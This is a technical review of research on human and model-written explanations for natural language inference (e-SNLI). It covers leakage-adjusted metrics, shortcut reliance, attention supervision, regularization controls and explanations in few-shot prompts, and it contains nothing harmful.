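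LAS₀ = (1/n₀) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the n₀ items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the n₁ items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. The observer predicts 774 of those 900 outputs correctly from the input alone and 891 with the explanation, a gain of 13 points. On the other 100 items, it predicts 70 correctly from the input alone and 65 with the explanation, a loss of 5 points. Over all 1,000 items, explanations raise its accuracy from 84.4% to 95.6%, or 11.2 points. The LAS is (13 − 5)/2 = 4 points, because the 100 items without leakage count for half of the score.

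The real results for SNLI are similar. With the pair and the human explanation, the observer was right 98.36% of the time, about ten points above a T5 model trained on the pairs alone. The human explanations had an LAS of 4.31, with a margin of error of about two points. Hase and colleagues also scored a system of their own that, like NILE, generates an explanation for every label. It scored 6.74, with a margin of 4.53. The margins overlap, and the score measures only how much an explanation helps this observer, so the higher score doesn't mean the system's explanations are better than people's.

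Even the human score is less certain than its margin suggests. When Hase and colleagues retrained the models with two other random seeds, the score was 1.68 and 5.34. With RoBERTa as the observer, it was −1.09 with a margin of 2.69, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part of the problem is that nearly all human explanations leak the label. If 97% do, the remaining 300 or so of the 9,824 test pairs determine half of the score. Those pairs are also likely to include many of the confusing explanations, because an unclear explanation can fail to reveal its label.

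Three of the researchers checked the T5 observer by doing its task themselves on 600 items. Their judgments of which explanations leak the label agreed fairly well with T5's, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but the correlation for how much an explanation helped was only 0.29. Explanations that didn't confuse a person often confused T5. LAS is therefore reasonable evidence that raw gains are too high, but it isn't precise enough to measure how much e-SNLI's explanations help.

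If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero and LAS is undefined. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had this problem on a set of yes-or-no questions when it replaced the human explanations with sentences that only state the answer. A simpler measure, the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation, was 0.406 for these answer-only sentences and 0.138 for the relevant facts that people had supplied. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) had proposed counting only information that is in neither the input nor the label, but on these questions its measure also ranked the answer-only sentences above the facts.

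Jiang and colleagues instead use a small model to find the words that give away the answer. They change those words to suit each possible answer, and train the observer to make predictions that hold across all the resulting versions of the explanation. On their measure, the facts scored 0.115, the facts with the answer added scored 0.119, and the answer alone scored 0.038, which is the desired order.

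They tested it on question answering, and e-SNLI would probably be harder because a word that gives away the label can also be part of the reason. In "A girl is not a boy", for example, an observer that ignores "not" avoids the leak but also loses the explanation.

### Whether human explanations help

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, also score explanations by their effect on a model's accuracy, but they distinguish between models that have and haven't learned to use them. If A(train, test) is accuracy under given conditions of training and testing, their measure, Treu, is

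Treu = [A(with, with) − A(without, without)] + [A(without, with) − A(without, without)].

The first bracket is the gain when a model has explanations in both training and testing. The second is the change when a model trained without explanations receives them in testing. In theory the total can range from −2 to 2.

Yao and colleagues applied this to two pretrained models, T5 and BART, and five datasets. Besides e-SNLI, these were two versions of CoS-E, a fuller set of explanations for the same kind of commonsense questions called ECQA, and ComVE, where the task is to find which of two sentences defies common sense. On both models ECQA came first, e-SNLI fourth and ComVE last. The results for e-SNLI were:

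| | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations in training or testing | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Explanations in testing only | 67.6% | 65.8% |
| Explanations in training and testing | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Treu, all pairs | −0.157 | −0.140 |
| Treu, entailment | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Treu, neutral | −0.483 | −0.227 |
| Treu, contradiction | 0.094 | −0.271 |

Yao and colleagues take the 98.1% as evidence that human explanations help once a model has learned to use them. But Treu doesn't adjust for leakage, and a classifier given only the explanation already gets about 97%, so the whole gain could come from reading the label off the explanation.

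Yao and colleagues' own experiments on the commonsense questions support this suspicion. With only a tenth of the CoS-E training data, a model that received explanations was right 87% of the time, and the full data raised this only to 90%. They conclude that training doesn't teach the model new knowledge from the explanations. Training with explanations may even interfere with learning the task. On ECQA, a model trained with explanations was about 99% accurate when it had them at test time but only 36% accurate without them, while a model trained and tested without explanations scored 57%.

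The fall to 67.6% is harder to interpret. Those models had never had a third sentence in their input, so adding any sentence would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation caused the fall, because annotators tend to use "not" and "cannot" when explaining neutral and contradictory pairs. That fits the results on neutral pairs, where accuracy fell by more than 40 points on both models. A model trained on SNLI learns to associate negation with contradiction, so "Not all advertisements are ad for beer" might well lead it to label a neutral pair as a contradiction.

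Negation fits the contradictions less well. Their explanations also contain plenty of it, yet the Treu score for contradictions is positive on T5 and strongly negative on BART. The scores by label are best treated as approximate, because they don't average to the overall score as they should when the labels are nearly balanced. Yao and colleagues offer negation only as a hypothesis, but they still advise annotators to avoid counterexamples. For neutral pairs this seems like bad advice. The possibility that the advertisement is for something other than beer shows that the pair's hypothesis may be false, and omitting it would make the explanation pointless just to suit a model that never learned to use explanations.

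### When a model contradicts itself

If a model chooses a label and then fills in a sentence of the matching form, it may well assert a fact for one pair and deny it for the next. *Make Up Your Mind!*, described earlier, searched for conflicts of this kind and found about 443 realistic ones. In one, the premise describes a family walking with a soldier. For the hypothesis "A group of people strolling", the model predicted entailment with the explanation "A family is a group of people". For a hypothesis in which the group was walking down a street, it predicted contradiction with the explanation "A family is not a group of people".

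Newer models have the same problem. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster search that also uses a database of everyday facts to swap words for their opposites. It found conflicts for 3.13% of SNLI test pairs with NILE and 12.88% with WT5, a version of T5 that outputs a label and an explanation together. The older search had found only 2.19% with WT5, so much of the difference between studies comes from how thoroughly they searched. On commonsense questions, people rated WT5's explanations above an older system's, yet WT5 contradicted itself about twice as often.

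Kumar and Talukdar cite the 2019 conflicts to support their view that the explain-first model picks a label and then writes an explanation to match. Camburu and colleagues are more cautious. A conflict could mean that at least one explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Or both explanations could be accurate and the model's reasoning faulty, for instance if it treated a family as a group of people for one hypothesis but not for the other. The two explanations alone don't show which of these happened, and the answer may differ from case to case.

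This is a serious limitation for someone trying to find out why a model fails. The model generated "A family is not a group of people" moments after producing the correct fact for the same premise, so teaching it what a family is might not fix the error. The conflict proves that one of the two statements is false, but it doesn't identify what went wrong in the model.

Jang and colleagues tried roughly this remedy by adding related facts from the database to each input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, and retraining the models. Conflicts fell from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE and from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5, though the change for WT5 was not statistically significant. The added facts were not always the ones a pair needed, so choosing them better might reduce conflicts further. On this evidence, though, missing knowledge accounts for only a small part of the conflicts.

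## Fine-tuning on explanations and reliance on shortcuts

Camburu and colleagues reported only average accuracy for their joint model, which could hide a change in how much it relied on shortcuts. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) scored models separately on pairs where common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without explanations, and repeated every run with five seeds. Because the standard T5 had already been trained on all of SNLI, they chose a version that had not.

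The models trained on explanations learned to output the label first and then the explanation. Their training data contained every pair twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and explanation, because early trials without the label-only copies gave worse results. All six models date from 2019, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Tests on which shortcuts fail

Ross and colleagues used four tests besides the ordinary SNLI test set:

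- HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its own words. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer", although every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. The only choice is between entailment and no entailment, so guessing scores 50%.
- The counterfactual pairs come from Kaushik and colleagues, who had people edit a premise or hypothesis so that the label changed. If the dogs in the earlier example run through a gymnasium instead of a field, "There are animals outdoors" changes from entailment to contradiction. A model that relies on the word "outdoors" gives the same answer both times.
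- SNLI-hard is the part of the SNLI test set that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only model got wrong.
- The misleading-word pairs are SNLI test pairs whose words all point to the wrong label.

For the last test, Ross and colleagues calculated how many standard errors each word's association with a label lies above chance. They treated anything above 2 as a shortcut and found 3,496 shortcuts. The strongest was an overlap of at least 80% between the hypothesis and the premise, which scored 140 for entailment. The word "for" scored 94 for neutral, and "sleeping" scored 81 for contradiction.

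A pair counts as easy if all its shortcuts point to the correct label and as hard if they all point to incorrect labels. Most pairs contain both kinds of shortcut and are excluded, leaving 76 easy and 333 hard pairs from a test set of nearly 10,000. The accuracy gap between the two groups measures reliance on shortcuts, but it is noisy because a single easy pair changes that group's accuracy by 1.3 points.

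### Gains with little data and losses with more

With small training sets, explanations made BART and GPT-2 somewhat more robust. For BART-large trained on 1,000 pairs, explanations raised accuracy from 71.20% to 72.95% on the counterfactual pairs and from 73.68% to 75.24% on SNLI-hard. Its accuracy on the full SNLI test set also rose by about a point.

With larger training sets, the effect tended to reverse. Every model except BART-large became less accurate on SNLI-hard and on the misleading-word pairs, and BART-base also got worse on HANS. Explanations lowered T5's HANS accuracy at every training size, but for T5-large they narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs with 5,000 or more training pairs.

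Within a model family, the larger version usually benefited more, or lost less, than the smaller one. Size did not predict the effect across families, so the effect may also depend on how a model was pretrained.

The effects of explanations on the counterfactual pairs and on HANS were also only weakly correlated (0.27) across all the models and training sizes. A model can therefore rely less on one kind of shortcut and just as much on another. The HANS results from the smallest training sets are particularly uninformative, because the models without explanations scored between 50% and 53%, barely better than guessing.

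Ross and colleagues don't explain why more data reversed the effect. One possible reason is that e-SNLI's explanations often follow a template for their label. After outputting "contradiction", a model can complete much of the explanation by putting "sleeping" and "running" into "One cannot be X and Y". Training on this pattern could strengthen the model's association between "sleeping" and contradiction, the shortcut that explanations were supposed to weaken. With only 1,000 pairs, the model may still learn enough about the task from the explanations to outweigh this harm. Nobody has tested this account directly.

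In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, a later NLI study, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) found much larger benefits. They trained BART, T5 and a related model called T0 on a third of e-SNLI and a third of Adversarial NLI. The e-SNLI portion contains about 183,000 pairs, more than Ross and colleagues' largest training set. Here too, the models gave the label before the explanation, as in "No it is neutral because…". The table gives accuracy without and then with explanations, averaged over three seeds. The HANS column covers one kind of HANS pair, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

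| Model | SNLI | SNLI-hard | Counterfactual pairs | HANS, unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 90.4 → 93.8% | 81.5 → 84.9% | 75.7 → 82.3% | 27.3 → 63.7% |
| T5-large | 90.9 → 94.4% | 82.1 → 88.7% | 77.1 → 87.3% | 35.6 → 27.6% |
| T5-3B | 91.7 → 95.1% | 84.0 → 89.7% | 79.3 → 88.3% | 46.3 → 30.3% |

Both studies found that explanations can make T5 worse on HANS, but nearly all their other results conflict. The Adversarial NLI pairs in the training data could explain part of the difference. But a gain of more than three points on ordinary SNLI is hard to reconcile with the earlier work of Wiegreffe and colleagues, who also trained T5 to output a label followed by an explanation and found no gain. Until someone repeats Kavumba and colleagues' experiment and finds the cause, it seems safer not to rely on gains of this size.

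Kavumba and colleagues also present more direct evidence that explanations prevent shortcuts. When T0 received only the hypothesis, the version trained on labels scored 63.7%, while the version trained on explanations scored 33.1%, which is chance level. They conclude that the second version had not learned the shortcuts. But a model that always outputs the same label would also score about 33%, so the result could mean that the missing premise disrupted the model's output. The evidence would be more convincing if it included which labels the model chose.

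Their other evidence is that explanations reduce the statistical association between hypothesis words and the output to about zero. But this statistic describes the training text, and adding a dozen words of explanation to each output changes it regardless of what the model learns. The statistic therefore can't show that a model stopped using the word "frowning" to predict contradiction.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

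Natural shortcuts are hard to study because nobody knows exactly how many there are or how much a model depends on each. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) added their own shortcuts. They reduced e-SNLI to two labels, entailment and not entailment, and selected 1,000 training pairs so that a chosen cue was present in every entailed pair and absent from every non-entailed pair. In the test set of 500 pairs, the cue no longer predicted the label.

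One cue was whether the input was longer than the median, another was whether its first verb was in the present tense, and a third was whether its first noun was plural. The fourth, which a person would have trouble noticing, was based on which of two groups of similar texts a program had sorted the input into.

Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, either on labels alone or on explanations followed by labels. Accuracy on e-SNLI was as follows:

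| Cue in the training data | Label only | Explanation, then label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Long input | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| Present tense | 76.0% | 86.6% |
| Group of similar texts | 70.6% | 89.2% |
| Plural noun | 69.0% | 85.4% |

On average, a planted cue lowered accuracy by 20.3 points without explanations and by 4.9 points with them. Explanations also reduced the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions from 0.494 to 0.179. Without a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

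The benefit depended heavily on model size. T5-base and BART-base, trained in the same way without a planted cue, fell from about 86% accuracy to 55.6% and 46.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Ross and colleagues found no such drop when they trained BART-base on the same number of pairs. But they put the label before the explanation, so a badly generated explanation could not affect the predicted label, and they kept the label-only copies in the training data.

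These failures also show why the drop in accuracy is a poor measure on its own. Planted cues lowered T5-base's accuracy by 18.5 points when it was fine-tuned without explanations and by only 10.5 points with them. The drop was smaller because the explanations had already made the model much less accurate. With the cues present, its average accuracy was 68.2% without explanations and 45.2% with them.

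Fine-tuning on explanations did protect GPT-3, raising its accuracy in the presence of a cue by 13 points. It is unclear whether this result applies to natural shortcuts. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of the similar-texts cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped only if the cue's correlation with the label was above 0.8. Single natural shortcuts have much weaker correlations. For example, "sleeping" is a strong sign of contradiction, but most contradictions don't contain it. SNLI has thousands of these weak shortcuts, and Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such a mixture.

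When a planted cue predicts the labels perfectly, there are also no training pairs that contradict it. If every entailed pair in the training data is long and every other pair is short, the labels fit "long means entailment" just as well as they fit inference. The explanations are then the only part of the training data that favours inference. In ordinary SNLI, many pairs already contradict each shortcut, so explanations add less.

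In addition, the explanations were unrelated to the planted cues. Annotators don't explain an entailment by saying that the sentence is long, so generating an explanation draws the model towards other features of the pair. Natural shortcuts are different because the words that predict a label often belong in the explanation too. For example, "The man cannot be sleeping and running" is a good explanation of a contradiction, but it includes "sleeping", the word in the hypothesis that most strongly predicts that label. Explanations could therefore keep a model from relying on sentence length without making it rely less on words like "sleeping".

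The two studies also differ in model size and in the order of the label and explanation. GPT-3 is more than 200 times as large as the largest model Ross and colleagues trained. A fair comparison would require planting cues in a model's training data and then testing the same model on natural shortcuts.

The protection did not require many human explanations. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human explanations as examples and had it explain the remaining training pairs, given their correct labels. Training on these model-written explanations raised e-SNLI accuracy in the presence of a cue by 10.1 points, compared with 13.1 points for human-written ones.

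### Using explanations to direct attention

Training a model to generate explanations is an indirect way to make it use the right words. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used the explanations to choose those words and trained the model to give them more weight. They used BERT, a 2018 model that outputs only a label.

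BERT places a special marker at the start of its input and predicts the label from the numbers it calculates for that marker. Each layer updates these numbers using information from all the words. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each word contributes. Each layer has twelve attention heads, and each head calculates its own set of weights.

In one example, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed", and the explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Stacey and colleagues give each word i of the pair a value eᵢ, which is 1 if the word also appears in the explanation and 0 otherwise. They ignore common words such as "a" and "is". In this pair, "dog" and "swims" in the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis receive a 1. Dividing by the total gives the desired attention for each word:

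dᵢ = eᵢ / Σₖ eₖ

Each of the four marked words therefore has a target of ¼, and every other word has a target of 0. Training then minimizes

L_total = L_label + (λ/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to word i, H is the number of heads they supervise, and λ sets the importance of the new term. The penalty grows as the actual weights move away from the targets. They obtained the best results with λ = 1 and only three of the twelve heads in the last layer, probably because different heads do different jobs and shouldn't all concentrate on the same words. In the terms that Hase and Bansal use, the explanations act as a prior. The model needs none at test time, so the label can't leak.

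Stacey and colleagues trained on all of SNLI with 25 random seeds. For the main results, they averaged the targets from the free-text explanations with those from the highlights.

| Test | BERT | BERT with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 72.52% | 73.36% |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% |
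| Adversarial NLI | 31.81% | 31.41% |

The gains are small but reliable, except on HANS, where the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The gain on SNLI-hard was about twice the gain on SNLI as a whole, as one would expect if the method reduced the use of shortcuts. The gains on MultiNLI also matter, because methods that raise accuracy on SNLI can lower it elsewhere. When Stacey and colleagues rebuilt LIREx, a system of four models that generates explanations and uses them to predict the label, it gained 1.02 points on SNLI but lost 0.85 on MultiNLI.

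Their method helped a stronger model less. DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, went from 92.59% to 92.69% on SNLI. DeBERTa had less room to improve, but the result gives little reason to expect a noticeable gain in current models.

When Stacey and colleagues supervised all twelve heads in BERT, the share of attention on the premise also rose, from 23% to 51%. A model that relies on hypothesis shortcuts makes little use of the premise, so this change may account for part of the gain on SNLI-hard.

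It is less clear whether the model learned from the reasons people gave. The method discards word order, so "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" has the same effect as a list of its main words. Hase and Bansal's 2022 workshop paper describes it as reducing explanations to a bag of words. In a smaller comparison on the SNLI development set, free-text explanations alone raised accuracy by 0.46 points and highlights alone by 0.52. Someone who wanted only this benefit could therefore ask annotators to mark words, which takes less effort than writing a sentence.

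### Whether any extra text would help

The extra task of generating text may keep a model from fitting its training labels too closely, whatever the text contains. Researchers test for this effect, known as regularization, by replacing the explanations with uninformative text.

Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each pair had an explanation written for a different pair. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the same 1,000 pairs without explanations.

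| Model | Counterfactual pairs: real / shuffled | SNLI-hard: real / shuffled | HANS: real / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.04 / −5.60 | −0.18 / −5.60 | +0.96 / −0.21 |
| BART-large | +1.75 / −2.11 | +1.56 / −1.81 | +0.44 / +0.86 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.80 / −2.45 | +0.59 / −3.72 | +1.42 / +0.96 |
| T5-large | +0.62 / −0.23 | −0.10 / −0.75 | −1.13 / +3.02 |

Except on HANS, shuffled explanations made every model worse, so extra text alone is not enough. However, Ross and colleagues apparently shuffled explanations across labels, as Dhaini and colleagues did, so some of the drop in performance may come from wording that contradicts the label rather than from lacking a good reason.

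Ludan and colleagues avoided the problem by exchanging explanations only between examples with the same label. On e-SNLI with three of the planted cues, GPT-3's accuracy averaged 75.4% without explanations, 76.6% with exchanged explanations and 84.3% with each example's own explanation. Their tables give two accuracies for the label-only model with the present-tense cue, and using the lower one would raise the gain from exchanged explanations from 1.2 to about 4.5 points. Either way, most of the gain from the original explanations depended on their matching the pair. Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations may help a little by distracting the model from the cue.

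Stacey and colleagues tested the attention method by randomly shuffling its target weights among the words of the premise and, separately, among those of the hypothesis. Accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, below the 89.77% of ordinary BERT, and it also fell on SNLI-hard and MultiNLI. The shuffled targets still gave the premise the same share of attention, so the model has to attend to suitable words, not just to the premise, for accuracy to improve.

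A stricter control would direct attention to all nouns and verbs, which a program can find without annotators. Nouns make up 46% of the highlighted words, and the supervised model mainly shifted its attention from punctuation and words like "the" to nouns, verbs and adjectives. If this control worked as well as the human explanations, researchers would not need to collect explanations for this purpose.

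When Kavumba and colleagues replaced explanations with random text, T0's accuracy fell from 88.4% without explanations to 21% with random characters and 0% with random words. A model that had learned nothing would still get about a third of the labels right by guessing, so an accuracy of zero suggests that T0 no longer produced usable labels. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the content of an explanation contributes.

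A more recent experiment outside NLI suggests a larger role for regularization. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, to rate how natural, thorough and relevant conversational replies are. Models of similar or larger size wrote the ratings and explanations in the training data, so none of the explanations came from people. Fine-tuning with explanations improved the model's ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality.

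Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with several kinds of random words. The mean squared error on naturalness ratings for AmazonQA, a collection of product questions, was 0.0169 without explanations and 0.0117 with real ones. Words drawn at random from all the explanations reduced the error to 0.0148, about 40% of the improvement from real explanations. This share varied widely between test sets, but real explanations always did best.

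Shah and colleagues compare the random words to the noise that researchers add to images when training vision models, but their results suggest that noise is only part of the reason the words help. On several test sets, random words from a dictionary were no better than no explanations, while words taken from real explanations helped consistently. Words from real explanations still contain some information about the task, because they show the model which vocabulary matters for judging a conversation.

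The effect may not carry over to NLI, where Ross and colleagues found that mismatched explanations usually did harm. It is still a good reason to include this kind of control before attributing a gain to the reasoning in the explanations.

The type of explanation can matter. Ross and colleagues also trained models on multiple-choice commonsense questions, for which annotators had explained either why the right answer is right or why the others are wrong. With 1,000 questions, explanations of the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, and explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1. Shortening the explanations of wrong answers to about the same length as those of right answers did not remove the loss. GPT-2 medium, however, gained slightly from both kinds.

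### Explanations or more labels

Writing an explanation takes longer than choosing a label, so anyone with a fixed budget has to decide whether explanations are worth the extra time. Hase and Bansal compare explanations with additional labels, although on an artificial task.

Each input in their task is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The first integer, the index, identifies two possible pairs of numbers, and the second integer, which is 1 or 2, selects the pair to count. For example, index 305 might stand for the pairs (12, 61) and (8, 33). If the second integer is 1, the label is positive when the list contains more 12s than 61s. The explanation states the index and both pairs. The training set has 5,000 lists and 500 different indices, so ten lists share each explanation.

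To classify a new list, their system searches the training data for relevant explanations and adds them to the input of RoBERTa, a 2019 model. During training it never retrieves the explanation of the list it is classifying, so an explanation can help only with lists other than the one it was written for. Accuracy was above 98% with retrieved explanations and about 62% without them. Using ten times as many labelled lists without explanations raised accuracy only to 87.11%.

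In this task, 5,000 examples with explanations were therefore more useful than 50,000 with labels alone. But the task suits explanations unusually well, because each explanation states the exact rule for nine other lists. When Hase and Bansal gave every list its own index, so that no retrieved explanation was exactly right, the gain from explanations shrank to 7.6 points if similar indices had similar rules and to 4.3 points if they did not. When they removed the index from the ordinary lists, the system could no longer find the right explanations, and its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

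Retrieving explanations did not improve performance on e-SNLI. One explanation in the dataset, "Not all babies are blonde", is enough to label a pair about a baby with a guitar, but it is almost no help with a pair about dogs or swimmers. RoBERTa has probably also learned from other text that babies have different hair colours. Hase and Bansal suggest that e-SNLI fails to meet at least one of six conditions their method needs, such as explanations being relevant to other examples, but they don't establish which.

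They also tested whether explanations could help a model ignore a misleading feature. In the training data for this experiment, counting the wrong pair of numbers always gave the same answer as counting the right pair. In the test data, the two counts agreed only half the time. Although the retrieved explanations were always relevant, test accuracy was about 75%, the score a model gets if it answers yes whenever either count is positive.

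This result is less encouraging than Ludan and colleagues' experiment with planted cues, probably in part because Hase and Bansal supplied the explanations as input, whereas GPT-3 had to learn to generate them. A model can use input explanations badly or ignore them without any penalty during training. Hase and Bansal's misleading feature was also of the same kind as the correct one and exactly as easy to calculate, while a planted cue such as sentence length has little to do with whether one sentence entails another.

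None of these NLI studies compares explanations with spending the same effort on more labels. The closest is a side experiment on e-SNLI in which Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one planted cue and increased the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 pairs. The extra labels raised the label-only model's average accuracy by 2.3 points, while adding explanations to the original 1,000 pairs raised it by about 4.5. This comparison is biased towards explanations because the 3,000 new pairs contained the same planted cue. Someone with money for more labels would do better to buy pairs that break the shortcut, such as counterfactual edits, but nobody has yet compared explanations with such pairs at equal cost.

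## Human and model-written explanations in prompts

A prompt needs only a few explanations, so the cost of human-written ones matters much less in prompting than in fine-tuning. But a language model can write explanations too, so human ones are worth collecting only if they work better than both the model's explanations and no explanations.

### Human explanations in early prompts

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, put 32 e-SNLI pairs with their human explanations into each prompt. They tested Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 on 250 other pairs. One version of the prompt gave the explanation before the label and the other gave it after, and the model answered in the same order.

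| Model | Labels only | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Explaining before answering lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 15 points and raised text-davinci-002's by 6.5 points. The gain is uncertain because it comes from only three sets of examples, and accuracy with explanations had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Ye and Durrett hesitated to draw conclusions from the gain because OpenAI had not published how text-davinci-002 differed from InstructGPT.

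They also read the explanations that InstructGPT gave after its labels. Of these, 98.8% supported the model's label, but only 62.0% of the labels were correct. Checking whether each explanation agreed with its label would therefore have caught almost none of the errors.

Ye and Durrett found another use for these explanations. InstructGPT gives each of the three labels a probability, and they trained a very small model to adjust the probabilities:

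p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the list of three probabilities, v is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. W and b are learned from extra labelled pairs, which need no human explanations. With 128 labelled pairs, 32 of them explained, accuracy was 59.4% with no adjustment, 65.4% when the adjustment used only p, and 68.5% when it also used v, so most of the improvement came from the probabilities.

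The number v is also a poor measure of whether an explanation gives a good reason for the label. The explanation may only be a clue to it, because e-SNLI's rules required workers to build their explanations of neutral pairs around words from the hypothesis.

### Explanations written by ChatGPT

A year later, model-written explanations had become good enough to compete with human-written ones. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with eight solved examples per prompt. The tests used SNLI, seven NLI test sets designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts (including HANS and Adversarial NLI), and two paraphrase datasets.

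The human explanations came from e-SNLI, with two exceptions. Adversarial NLI used the reasons given by its own annotators, and the researchers supplied the explanations for paraphrases. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the alternative explanations, either from an instruction alone or after seeing one human explanation for each label. The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets.

| Model | No explanations | Human | ChatGPT, instruction only | ChatGPT, shown human examples |
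|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3% | 53.5% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |

Including human explanations in prompts raised average accuracy across the test sets for two models and lowered it for three. All five models improved on ordinary SNLI, by 0.2 to 6.1 points, so the losses came from the other sets. On Adversarial NLI, the annotators' own reasons changed accuracy by between −5.2 and +4.1 points. Every model did better with ChatGPT's explanations than with human ones, but only when ChatGPT had first seen a few human explanations.

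He and colleagues think that the human explanations did worse because models learned from them to copy the input. One test pair has the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her". When prompted with human examples, Zephyr explained that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her. When prompted with ChatGPT's examples, it explained that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. The second explanation contains hardly more reasoning than the first, but it names the relation between the sentences, so the model only has to repeat it as the label. ChatGPT's explanations may therefore work better because they state the conclusion, which people could easily do too.

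The length of the explanations also affected accuracy. Without human examples, ChatGPT wrote long explanations, and models that imitated them became inconsistent. When He and colleagues asked it for shorter ones, still without human examples, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.2% for Mistral, from 58.1% to 62.3% for Zephyr and from 58.8% to 63.4% for Vicuna. All three models were more accurate than with human explanations. Much of the benefit of giving ChatGPT human examples apparently came from shorter explanations, which it can also be instructed to write.

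Explaining the examples in a prompt helped GPT-3.5 more on harder NLI sets than choosing more suitable examples did. For each test pair, He and colleagues had a program search the training data for a varied set of relevant examples, which they presented without explanations. This raised GPT-3.5's score from 71.9% to 77.4% on SNLI but lowered it from 61.4% to 59.5% on the seven harder sets. With ChatGPT's explanations, the model scored 75.5% on SNLI and 69.8% on the harder sets.

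### Four sources compared on e-SNLI

The most detailed comparison is *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, in which Dhaini and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on e-SNLI and five other datasets. Each prompt had six solved examples, all of them items that the model had got wrong when it saw no examples, on the theory that they would correct its mistakes. The explanations came from four sources:

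- The e-SNLI annotators, whose explanations averaged 11 words.
- The tested model itself, which received the correct label and wrote three steps, usually 50 to 75 words in all.
- GPT-4o-mini, which received the correct label and wrote one sentence.
- o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which followed the same instructions.

The table gives e-SNLI accuracy when the six examples were a random choice from the model's errors, averaged over five runs.

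| Tested model | No explanations | Human | Its own | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama 70B | 73.5% | 80.7% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Llama 8B | 66.0% | 67.8% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.9% | 60.9% | 59.1% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Average | 72.4% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% |

Human explanations ranked first on this task, but they beat having no explanations by only 0.2 points. Dhaini and colleagues take the ranking as a sign that human explanations offer "especially valuable corrective signals" for the task. The e-SNLI sample has 168 pairs, six of which are in the prompt, so 0.2 points is about one more correct answer across all four models combined. The spread between runs implies a standard error of roughly 1.6 points for the difference, eight times the gain.

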